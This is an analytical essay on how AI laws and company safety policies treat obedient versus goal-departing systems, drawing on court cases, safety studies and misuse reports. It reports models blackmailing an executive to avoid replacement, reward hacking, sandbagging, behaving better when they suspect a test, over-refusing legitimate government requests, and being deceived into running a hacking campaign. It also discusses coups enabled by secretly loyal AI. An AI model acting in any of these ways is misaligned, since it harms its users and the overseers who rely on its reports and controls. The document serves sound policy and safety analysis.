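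Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act defines a serious incident by its results, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An ordered attack that paralyses a hospital fits this definition at least as well as a runaway job that does the same.

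The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of control.

An obedient model can bring about the first three by doing what a malicious user asks. The code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals as possible sources of loss of control. It also lists a model autonomously creating or improving other AI, which a company may have ordered it to do. A laboratory that tells an obedient agent to design and train its successor could lose control of the successor even though the agent followed its instructions.

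The code's sources of risk include a model's tendency towards "lawlessness", meaning that it acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in its position would have. An agent that obeys the order to attack without hesitation shows this tendency. A developer following the code therefore has reason to test for obedience to unlawful orders as well as disobedience to lawful ones.

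Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious use of agents, while the code that interprets it requires extensive precautions against such use. They also criticise the assumption in the act that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is doubtful for an agent that adapts its behaviour over many steps. This criticism applies whether or not the adaptation serves the user.

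The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it covers neither of the radar-hunting drones. For the obedient drone, this exemption removes much more regulation than any definition of autonomy in the civilian texts does.

### The British and Chinese civilian texts

In its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. It explained autonomy by saying that some systems can make decisions "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". This is broader than a goal-departure test, because a decision can lack express intent without going against anyone's wishes. The user who orders a rewrite, for example, does not express an intent for each of the thousands of function names the agent chooses. Because "or" joins the two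 conditions, the absence of ongoing control is also enough, so the agent qualifies in all three jobs.

The British account of adaptivity is closer to China's evolution criterion for weapons. According to the white paper, trained systems often develop new forms of inference that their programmers did not directly envision. But the government used adaptivity and autonomy only to describe what regulators should think about. It left existing regulators to apply five broad principles in their own fields and created no new legal duties, so little depended on whether a particular system was autonomous. The Ministry of Defence had required in 2017 that an autonomous machine understand its commander's intent, whereas six years later a civilian department required only that the machine act without anybody's express intent.

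China's civilian guidance is also broader than its position on weapons. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that future systems might acquire outside resources, replicate themselves, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Unlike the five traits of an unacceptable weapon, these departures from human goals are one danger in a long list, and the other dangers don't depend on them. The list separately includes cyberattacks by people who use AI.

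The Chinese framework also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which an obedient model can cause by faithfully answering its user's questions. Here the phrase refers to losing control of the knowledge, not the model. The English phrase in the European code doesn't have this meaning, so negotiators who agreed that "loss of control" was a shared concern could have different events in mind. The Chinese framework is guidance for developers and users, not a law with penalties.

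### What the companies test for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that says which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. These policies served as a foundation for the EU's rules and two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an Oxford research institute. The state laws now require large developers to have such a policy and fine them for breaking it, but let the developers decide most of what it contains.

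Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Until 2026 the policy paired capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 substantially changed this structure in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in effect since July and relies on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review and recommendations for the whole industry.

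The thresholds remain mostly about what a model can do. Anthropic distinguishes help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. It has also long had thresholds for automating AI research. The March 2025 version of its policy set one at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another at dramatically accelerating progress. An agent that crosses either threshold may still be doing what the company wants.

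Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which is the policy's main provision on models departing from human goals. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that can to some extent act independently and covertly. But a model can reach this threshold without having sabotaged anything or being inclined to. The policy considers what could happen if the model's efforts were directed at sabotage, deliberately or by accident, which includes a disloyal employee using a perfectly obedient model.

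The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. This nearly describes an attack ordered by a person, since the person provides the goal and the model chooses the means.

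OpenAI has since announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, whereas it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. It based this judgment on test results and expert assessments of what the model could do, and did not need evidence that the model had disobeyed.

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement works the same way. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Suppose OpenAI's managers tell the software agent to design experiments, run them, and use the results to train a better model, and the agent does so tirelessly and honestly. It would cross the threshold because it followed instructions so well. An agent that spent half its time on its own projects might stay below it.

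Obedience does affect which safeguards apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that a High rating in biology calls for security controls and, when outsiders use the model, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity calls for these and probably also for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. OpenAI thus decides whether to act by measuring a model's capability, then prepares for both a malicious user and a disobedient model. This approach is sensible because, as Reed and colleagues point out about AI supply chains in general, developers know their models' limitations and failures before release but do not know how people will use them.

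OpenAI deals with goal departure more directly in its "research categories". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that these include whether a model can hide its capabilities, evade safeguards, replicate itself or prevent its own shutdown. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes them as areas that are poorly understood or lack sufficient evaluation methods, unlike the tracked categories, which have established safeguards. The framework therefore attaches a less definite consequence to the behaviour that most resembles the runaway job than to the ability to attack a network on command.

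*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, compares the evaluators named in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5. Outside organisations examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities, and one looked for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, but none assessed self-improvement. The essay also objects that the framework never defines a "superhuman research-scientist". If the essay is right, a form of deception received independent scrutiny, while the threshold that an obedient research agent is most likely to cross depended on OpenAI's own judgement. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that judgement, so the lack of outside assessment is the more worrying omission.

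The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for misuse (biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and for accelerating or automating AI research. Its approach to misalignment is more exploratory. Google DeepMind looks for a model with enough awareness of its situation, and enough ability to act undetected, that the company could no longer rule out the model undermining human control. This test also measures ability, so a model with no harmful goals could meet it, and Google DeepMind would still want extra monitoring.

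| Threshold | Company | Can an obedient model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | All three | Yes, by answering a user's questions |
| Serious cyberattacks | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Yes, by carrying out a user's order |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | All three | Yes, by doing the company's own work |
| Harmful manipulation | Google DeepMind | Yes, by running a campaign for a user |
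| Opportunity for high-stakes sabotage | Anthropic | Yes, if it has the access and the ability |
| Ability to undermine human control | Google DeepMind | Yes, though the main fear is that it would act against orders |
| Sandbagging and undermining safeguards | OpenAI, as research categories | It might show the ability if a tester asked, but not the tendency |

Companies have a practical reason to base thresholds on what a model can do. They can test whether a model is able to hack by giving it a hacking task, but to find out whether it would ever hack unasked, they have to predict its behavior in situations they cannot all reproduce. A policy that required safeguards only after proof of misalignment would also come too late to prevent the first serious failure. However, capability thresholds place the same restrictions on a fully obedient model as on a misaligned one, which may frustrate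 the obedient model's honest users.

### Do any of these rules reach only misaligned systems?

None of these rules and policies, taken as a whole, leaves obedient AI systems unregulated. Each one covers such systems if the underlying model is large or capable enough, and most cover some of their worst uses.

| Instrument | What brings a model within it | Ordered attack | Runaway job |
|---|---|---|---|
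| Vetoed California bill | Computing power and cost | Covered if it risked critical harm | Reportable if it increased that risk |
| SB 53, amended RAISE, Illinois | Computing power | A catastrophic risk if large enough and without meaningful oversight | A catastrophic risk if large enough |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Capability, which the act presumes from computing power | Cyber-offence risk | Loss-of-control risk |
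| UK white paper | A description, with no new duties | Described as AI | Described as AI |
| Chinese framework | Guidance on all AI | Listed as misuse | Listed as loss of control at the extreme |
| Company policies | Measured capability | Cyber thresholds and misuse safeguards | Misalignment safeguards and research categories |

Only individual clauses depend on whether an AI system departs from human goals. The clearest examples are the items on evading control and deceiving the developer in SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. These laws also have other triggers, so deleting those items would weaken the laws' coverage of runaway jobs without improving their coverage of attacks that a person orders. Obedient systems get clearly lighter treatment only in the reporting of near misses, and lawmakers could correct that by adding attempted misuse to the list of incidents.

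Size thresholds exempt far more obedient systems than any test of disobedience does. A user who wants to attack a hospital may find that a smaller, freely downloadable model is good enough and that no developer monitors its use. If the model's training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it is not a frontier model under SB 53. The RAISE Act of 2025 would have covered smaller models that a developer trained from a frontier model's knowledge at a computing cost of more than $5 million, but the 2026 amendment dropped that provision. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislators found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

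## Whether goal departure can be identified, and whose goals count

Applying any rule about goal departure requires someone to determine which goals the machine had to follow and whether it followed them. Both seem easy in the example of the drone that changes its list, because a single commander wrote that list. In 2026 two American courts faced a harder case, in which a model's maker and its military customer wanted different things from the same software.

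### A safeguard to the maker, disobedience to the customer

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in February that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of the department's contracts and subcontracts.

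Anthropic restricts the use of Claude partly by contract and partly by training. The contract binds the customer, but the company cannot enforce it technically or see how the department uses the model. Training can make the model itself decline a task. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this. The company presumably wanted the model to be careful with dangerous questions about disease, but that caution kept the agency's scientists from using it for some of their work.

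On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Its ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), a reading under which a safeguard can count as manipulation.

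Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA makes the same objection in its commentary *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary, although Congress's own words describe different threats.

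A month before the appeals ruling, the California court set aside a parallel designation under another law, which requires an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The two rulings can both stand because the definitions differ. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

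The courts weren't defining autonomy, and the appeals court used "autonomously" only in the operational sense, for tasks that Claude carries out without ongoing direction. But both sides worried about goal departure. Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in mass surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended, failures that would serve nobody's goals. The Pentagon feared that Claude would stop working mid-operation because of restrictions its maker had chosen, which would put Anthropic's goals ahead of the military's.

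The same conflict could arise over the obedient drone. Suppose its maker ships a version that attacks only after a person has confirmed each target. The commander sends it out without a radio link and orders it to strike anyway. It finds the radar, receives no confirmation and flies home. The drone has disobeyed its commander but done what its maker designed it to do. If a treaty covered only weapons that depart from their commander's goals, it would cover this drone and exempt the one that strikes without confirmation.

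| What the drone does | By the commander's goals | By the maker's goals | By the state's goals | By the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes a hospital, as ordered | Obeys | Departs, if the maker forbids such use | Departs, if the rules of engagement protect hospitals | Violates it, unless the hospital has lost its protection |
| Flies home because nobody confirmed the target | Departs | Obeys | Depends on whether the state wanted the safeguard | Complies |
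| Adds an enemy radar to its list and strikes it | Departs | Obeys, if the engineers meant it to find new targets | Departs, if state policy requires approval | Doubtful, since nobody checked the target first |

### Naming the principal

Drafters can reply that they only need to specify whose goals count. The American directive on autonomous weapons refers to commanders and operators, and California's SB 53 refers to the developer or user. For weapons, there is a good case for using the commander's goals, because a commander answers to a government and to military law, while a supplier answers mainly to its owners. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a version of this argument in support of the Pentagon, objecting to the operational uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over its lawful military uses. Anthropic itself accepted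 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

This reply mostly works for weapons, but both possible standards have drawbacks. If the commander's goals count, a drone that bombs a hospital on command does not depart from them. A drafter could avoid that result by making the law the standard. But then an obedient drone departs from the standard whenever its orders are unlawful, so the test no longer excludes obedient systems. The treaty could also cover the same drone on one mission but not the next, depending on its orders.

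A general-purpose model has no chain of command. Its developer, the business that builds a product on it and the person typing the request can each have a legitimate claim on what it does. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine and told it to make a profit. Employees asked for discounts and Claude gave them steep ones, obeying its customers at its owner's expense. SB 53's phrase "developer or user" doesn't specify whether such an agent should have refused its owner or its customers.

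### Doing exactly what it was told

Even with a single principal, what that person says and what that person wants can differ. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, describes a program they trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, and the program learned to maximise points. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race.

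Like the vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt to pick it up again, the program followed its instruction but not its designers' intention.

Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*, apply this problem to weapons. In their view, the challenge lies more in making sure a weapon kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects than in its ability to kill. They examine why good goals are hard to specify, why an intelligent system can pursue a foolish one, and why apparently simple solutions may not work. In a well-known thought experiment that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described in 2023, a drone earns points for destroying air-defence missiles and attacks its operator because the operator keeps forbidding strikes. Subtracting points for harming the operator would remove one bad strategy, but it wouldn't give the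 drone the goal its designers meant.

A goal-departure test therefore has to be based on either the instruction or the intention. The instruction is easier to prove because it is usually written down or built into the software, but under a test based on it, neither the boat nor Hamilton's drone would count as departing from human goals. The intention is what people care about, but it is in somebody's head, and people may have reasons to misreport it. After a disaster, the user will want to say that nobody intended it, while a manufacturer seeking exemption from the rule will want to say that the literal objective was all anyone intended.

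The best reply is that people routinely infer intentions from context. Judges interpret contracts in light of their purpose, and armies include the commander's intent in orders so that subordinates can interpret the rest. Language models can often infer intentions too. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI-research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. If a model can state the intention it departed from, that intention is clear enough for a regulator.

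But some orders have no settled intention behind them. Suppose the swarm is ordered to keep enemy vehicles off a bridge until dawn and does so by destroying the bridge. The order did not forbid this. The commander may have needed the bridge the next day, or may never have thought about whether it should be left standing. In the second case, the commander had no intention that the swarm could depart from, and whatever the commander says afterwards will be a new decision.

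Incompetence can also look like departure from a goal. The vending-machine agent also sold metal cubes below cost. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The objective, to make a profit, was clear enough, and there is no sign that Claude was pursuing anything else. A definition that counts every unintended result as departure would treat an incompetent agent the same as one pursuing other goals. If it counts only the pursuit of other goals, investigators have to tell inability from unwillingness, and the accounts may look the same in both cases.

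### Judging a departure before it happens

A regulator can observe an actual departure from human goals only after it has happened, which is too late for a rule that requires tests before a weapon's first use. The rule therefore has to cover any machine that *could* depart from those goals, and it is hard to find a sophisticated system that couldn't. In the California case, no one disputed that large language models can give responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, or that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. On that basis, every agent built on such a model could depart from human goals, including one that has rewritten programs without incident for a year.

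China's evolution criterion has a similar weakness, because some of what a learning weapon will do is always hard to foresee. As a result, a definition that its drafters meant to be narrow would cover most modern systems. People who want obedient systems regulated might welcome that, but it would be unwelcome to states that accepted the definition because it seemed to exempt their existing weapons.

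The capacity test also fails to distinguish between suppliers. The Pentagon conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The California court observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

The judges disagreed about what to do with this uncertainty. The Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it can't access or alter a model once the model is running on the department's systems. The dispute then turned to models that did not yet exist. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that it hardly mattered which version the court considered, because AI would be "totally different" in three months. Bloomberg Government's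 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes him calling the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

According to Courthouse News, Anthropic's lawyer replied that this left only a fear of future limitations "that the secretary can't detect", which the department could deal with in less intrusive ways when it bought new models. The department and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and the California court found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The appeals court was more deferential and accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use.

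A customer can reasonably stop buying from a supplier because of a suspicion, although the designation went further than that. A term that sets the scope of a regulation needs a firmer basis, because the same suspicion applies to every supplier of a comparable model.

Drafters can make the capacity more specific, as France did in 2021 by asking whether a weapon can change its mission framework without human validation. If the obedient drone keeps its target list in memory that its software cannot write to, an inspector can verify this quickly. This test works well for simple weapons, but not for an agent built on a language model, which receives its goal as text alongside web pages, emails and its own notes. No component holds the goal in a form that an inspector can lock, so the regulator has to estimate how likely the agent is to depart from its goal and in what circumstances.

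### Models that recognise a test

Researchers estimate dispositions by putting models in staged situations. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study for Anthropic by Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, tested sixteen models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to have the model replaced. The new management's plans also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Nobody asked for blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced it but did not eliminate it.

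The scenario was artificial, in that the researchers deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The scenario also raises again the question of whose goals count, because a model that resisted its replacement could be described as defending the goal its instructions gave it.

The most important result for a regulator came from a variant in which Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

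Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They reported the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models sometimes reasoned that they were being tested, and the study found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so it may account for some of the improvement.

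Developers have since treated test awareness as a problem in its own right in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

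If a rule applied only to systems that had shown goal departure, these errors would mostly cause it to miss the systems it was written for, because a model that recognises tests will tend to look more obedient than it is. Some machines don't pose this problem. A radar-hunting drone with fixed software, for example, can't detect that it is on a test range, though it may still behave differently over a battlefield because the signals there are different.

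Test awareness can itself be studied. Researchers discovered it through testing and measured the gap between 6.5 and 55.1 per cent. Examiners can make their scenarios more realistic, look at a model's internal activity as well as its answers, and keep monitoring it after release. These methods can't show for certain that a model will stay faithful, but they can produce an estimate with a known weakness, which a regulator can allow for by requiring a margin of safety.

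### How regulators judge cars and medicines

Regulators already make decisions on estimates of this kind. Nobody can say in advance which patient will react badly to a new medicine, so the manufacturer runs trials, the authority compares the rate of harm with the benefit, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. Carmakers crash a few vehicles to show how the rest will perform in a crash. An authority could likewise require evidence that an agent departs from its instructions in less than a stated share of realistic trials, and could withdraw its approval if later reports were worse. The American directive already requires something similar of the armed forces, which must keep unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

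Products that behave differently under test are not new either. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen diesel cars recognised emissions tests, and that on the road the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators later added emissions tests on public roads. The episode is encouraging because testing recovered from it, but it also shows that the result of a test for goal departure can depend on whose goals count. The software did what Volkswagen's engineers wanted, so a test only for departures from the maker's goals would have found nothing wrong.

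The comparison with cars and medicines supports testing for goal departure as a condition of approval, but not using it to decide which systems the law covers. Medicines law covers a pill because somebody offers it as a treatment, whether or not it has side effects.

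## Harm done by systems that follow instructions

A law that regulated only machines that had departed from human goals would miss three sources of harm, even if inspectors could identify those machines with certainty. Whoever instructs a machine may have bad aims. A machine may pursue a lawful aim faster, or on a larger scale, than anyone can supervise. And many agents, each following its own user's instructions, may together produce a result that none of the users chose.

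### A spying campaign that AI mostly carried out

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them and the final choice of what to steal. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

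Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers deceived it about who they were and what the work was for. Claude then obeyed its users while departing from its developer's rules. Under a test based on the user's goals, this would not count as a departure. California's category of attacks without meaningful human oversight might not have covered the campaign either, regardless of the damage, because humans approved the main steps.

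Claude often overstated its findings to the hackers and sometimes made up data, such as login details that didn't work, so they had to check its results. In this case, Claude's departure from its users' goals gave the victims some protection.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described the same method among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access credentials for more than forty companies in about 34 hours. Humans still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

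In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that Google's analysts believe they have found an intrusion with no human involved at any stage. The hackers' system watched for security updates to common software, worked out which flaw each update fixed, and attacked machines that still had it. The system had more operational autonomy than Claude had in 2025, and nothing in Google's account suggests that it did anything its owners didn't want.

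### Seizing power without willing helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider the most extreme harm that obedient systems could do. Their argument has five steps.

1. Anyone who wants to seize a country illegally needs the help of many people, including soldiers, police and officials.
2. Those people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.
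3. AI systems that could do these people's work would make their cooperation unnecessary.
4. Whoever controls such systems could make them loyal to one person or a small group.
5. A small group could therefore succeed where it would once have failed for lack of helpers.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or other leader could openly deploy AI systems that answer only to them. Someone at a developer could build *secret loyalties* into a model, so that it appears to serve its customers but works for a hidden principal when it matters. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

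A test based on departure from human goals would catch only some of this harm. It would miss systems that are openly loyal to a leader and systems that only a few people can access, because both do what their users want. Whether it would catch a model with a secret loyalty depends on whose goals count. Such a model acts against its customers' goals, but if the developer's own management planted the loyalty, the model is doing what the developer wants.

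The third step is the easiest to doubt. AI can already hack networks and do much office work, but holding a capital city takes people in the streets or many armed machines. A plotter doesn't have to replace everyone, however. If drones cut the number of willing soldiers a coup needs from ten thousand to one thousand, the coup becomes easier to organise. The argument also relies on the plotters' opponents not having equally good AI, which is why exclusive access matters so much to it.

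A coup plotter who fears that an AI army might turn on its owner has a reason not to build one. Better methods of making AI follow its principal's goals would remove that fear. Research that reduces the risk of goal departure could therefore make this kind of coup more attractive, unless it also limits what a principal can order.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) aim to limit what principals can order. They call an agent *loyal* if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions, and they distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. An *AI henchman* breaks the law when doing so serves its principal and the risk seems worth taking. A *law-following AI* serves its principal only within the law and refuses illegal orders.

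They start by observing that people can use a capable agent to commit many crimes, and that the agent's loyalty alone won't prevent this. The usual remedy is to hold the principal liable afterwards. This partly works, because even a henchman has reason to avoid offences that could cost its principal money. But liability also gives the henchman reason to prefer offences that are hard to detect or trace. The remedy is weakest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A government staffed by henchmen would also lack human employees who might refuse an unlawful order, a loss that also worries Davidson and his colleagues.

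O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and to require developers to design agents that fulfil those duties. They think programmers no longer need to translate a few statutes into code, as earlier writers imagined, because language models can read laws, reason about them and even consult a lawyer in hard cases. They would start with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. In high-stakes settings, above all government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that an agent must follow the law even when someone instructs it otherwise.

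The proposal would require a drone to refuse to bomb a hospital, and a test based on the commander's goals would count that refusal as a departure. But refusal depends on the agent knowing the facts. In 2025, the hackers got round Claude's training against harmful conduct by lying to it. A corrupt government could lie to its agents too, or it could change the law first, since an agent that follows the law would enforce a tyrannical statute as readily as a fair one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) also examines whether law alignment is technically feasible. If models can recognise tests, their obedience to the law would be harder to verify. Refusal would still be useful, because a plotter who has to deceive thousands of agents, consistently and for months, faces something like the old problem of persuading thousands of people.

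### Targets faster than anyone can check

A principal with a lawful aim can also cause harm by pursuing it faster than people can check the results. Attacking enemy fighters is lawful, but each attack depends on someone correctly identifying the target. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) describes the common worry that AI will speed up decisions on the use of force until practical control becomes impossible. He adds that an operator may have every means of control, including an off switch, but no obligation to use them.

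The best-known case is Israel's war in Gaza, which involves software that recommends targets to people, not weapons that attack by themselves. The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to help produce targets quickly. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said in a 2023 interview that the system generated a hundred targets a day during the May 2021 fighting, whereas the military had previously produced about fifty a year in Gaza.

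The most serious allegations come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 that cites six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that a second system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also said that officers often spent about twenty seconds on each person before approving a strike, despite knowing that the system was wrong about one time in ten. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

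If the officers' account is right, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes. Those mistakes would be hard to describe as departures from human goals, because commanders who use a system knowing its error rate have accepted the errors, and the software is doing what they expect.

Speed alone doesn't explain such a practice. An officer who spent ten minutes on each target could review 48 in an eight-hour shift, so two or three officers could handle the hundred a day that Kochavi described. A navy that relies on Phalanx against missiles can't add reviewers in this way, but an army that generates targets over days can usually choose between hiring more reviewers, striking fewer targets and checking less carefully. Holland Michel suggests building the check into the software, for example by making the user confirm from other sources that no civilians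 are near before the system accepts an approval. This would help against carelessness, but an army that wanted speed could switch it off.

Adding reviewers can't help once an AI system acts without asking for approval. The 2025 spying campaign made several requests a second at its peak. If a security company ran a lawful test of a client's network at that pace, nobody could read each action before it happened, so the company would have to limit in advance which machines the agent could access. Those limits are useful whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

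### Many faithful agents and a result nobody chose

A group of users can do badly even when each has a reasonable aim and an AI agent that serves it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five current models in 77 simulated scenarios. In each, several users wanted something from a shared resource that couldn't satisfy them all. The resources included researchers' overnight computing budget, programmers' queue for adding code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic for patients, and friends' joint food order or holiday booking.

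The experiment compared ways of serving the same users. A *coordinator* was a single agent that acted for everybody. In a *peer-to-peer team*, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. A *silent team* was the same but without messaging. Nobody gave the teams a shared goal. The results for one model, Claude Opus 5, show how much the gap varied.

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team |
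|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Value of the code added in time, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Group order or booking | One user's special request met | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's |

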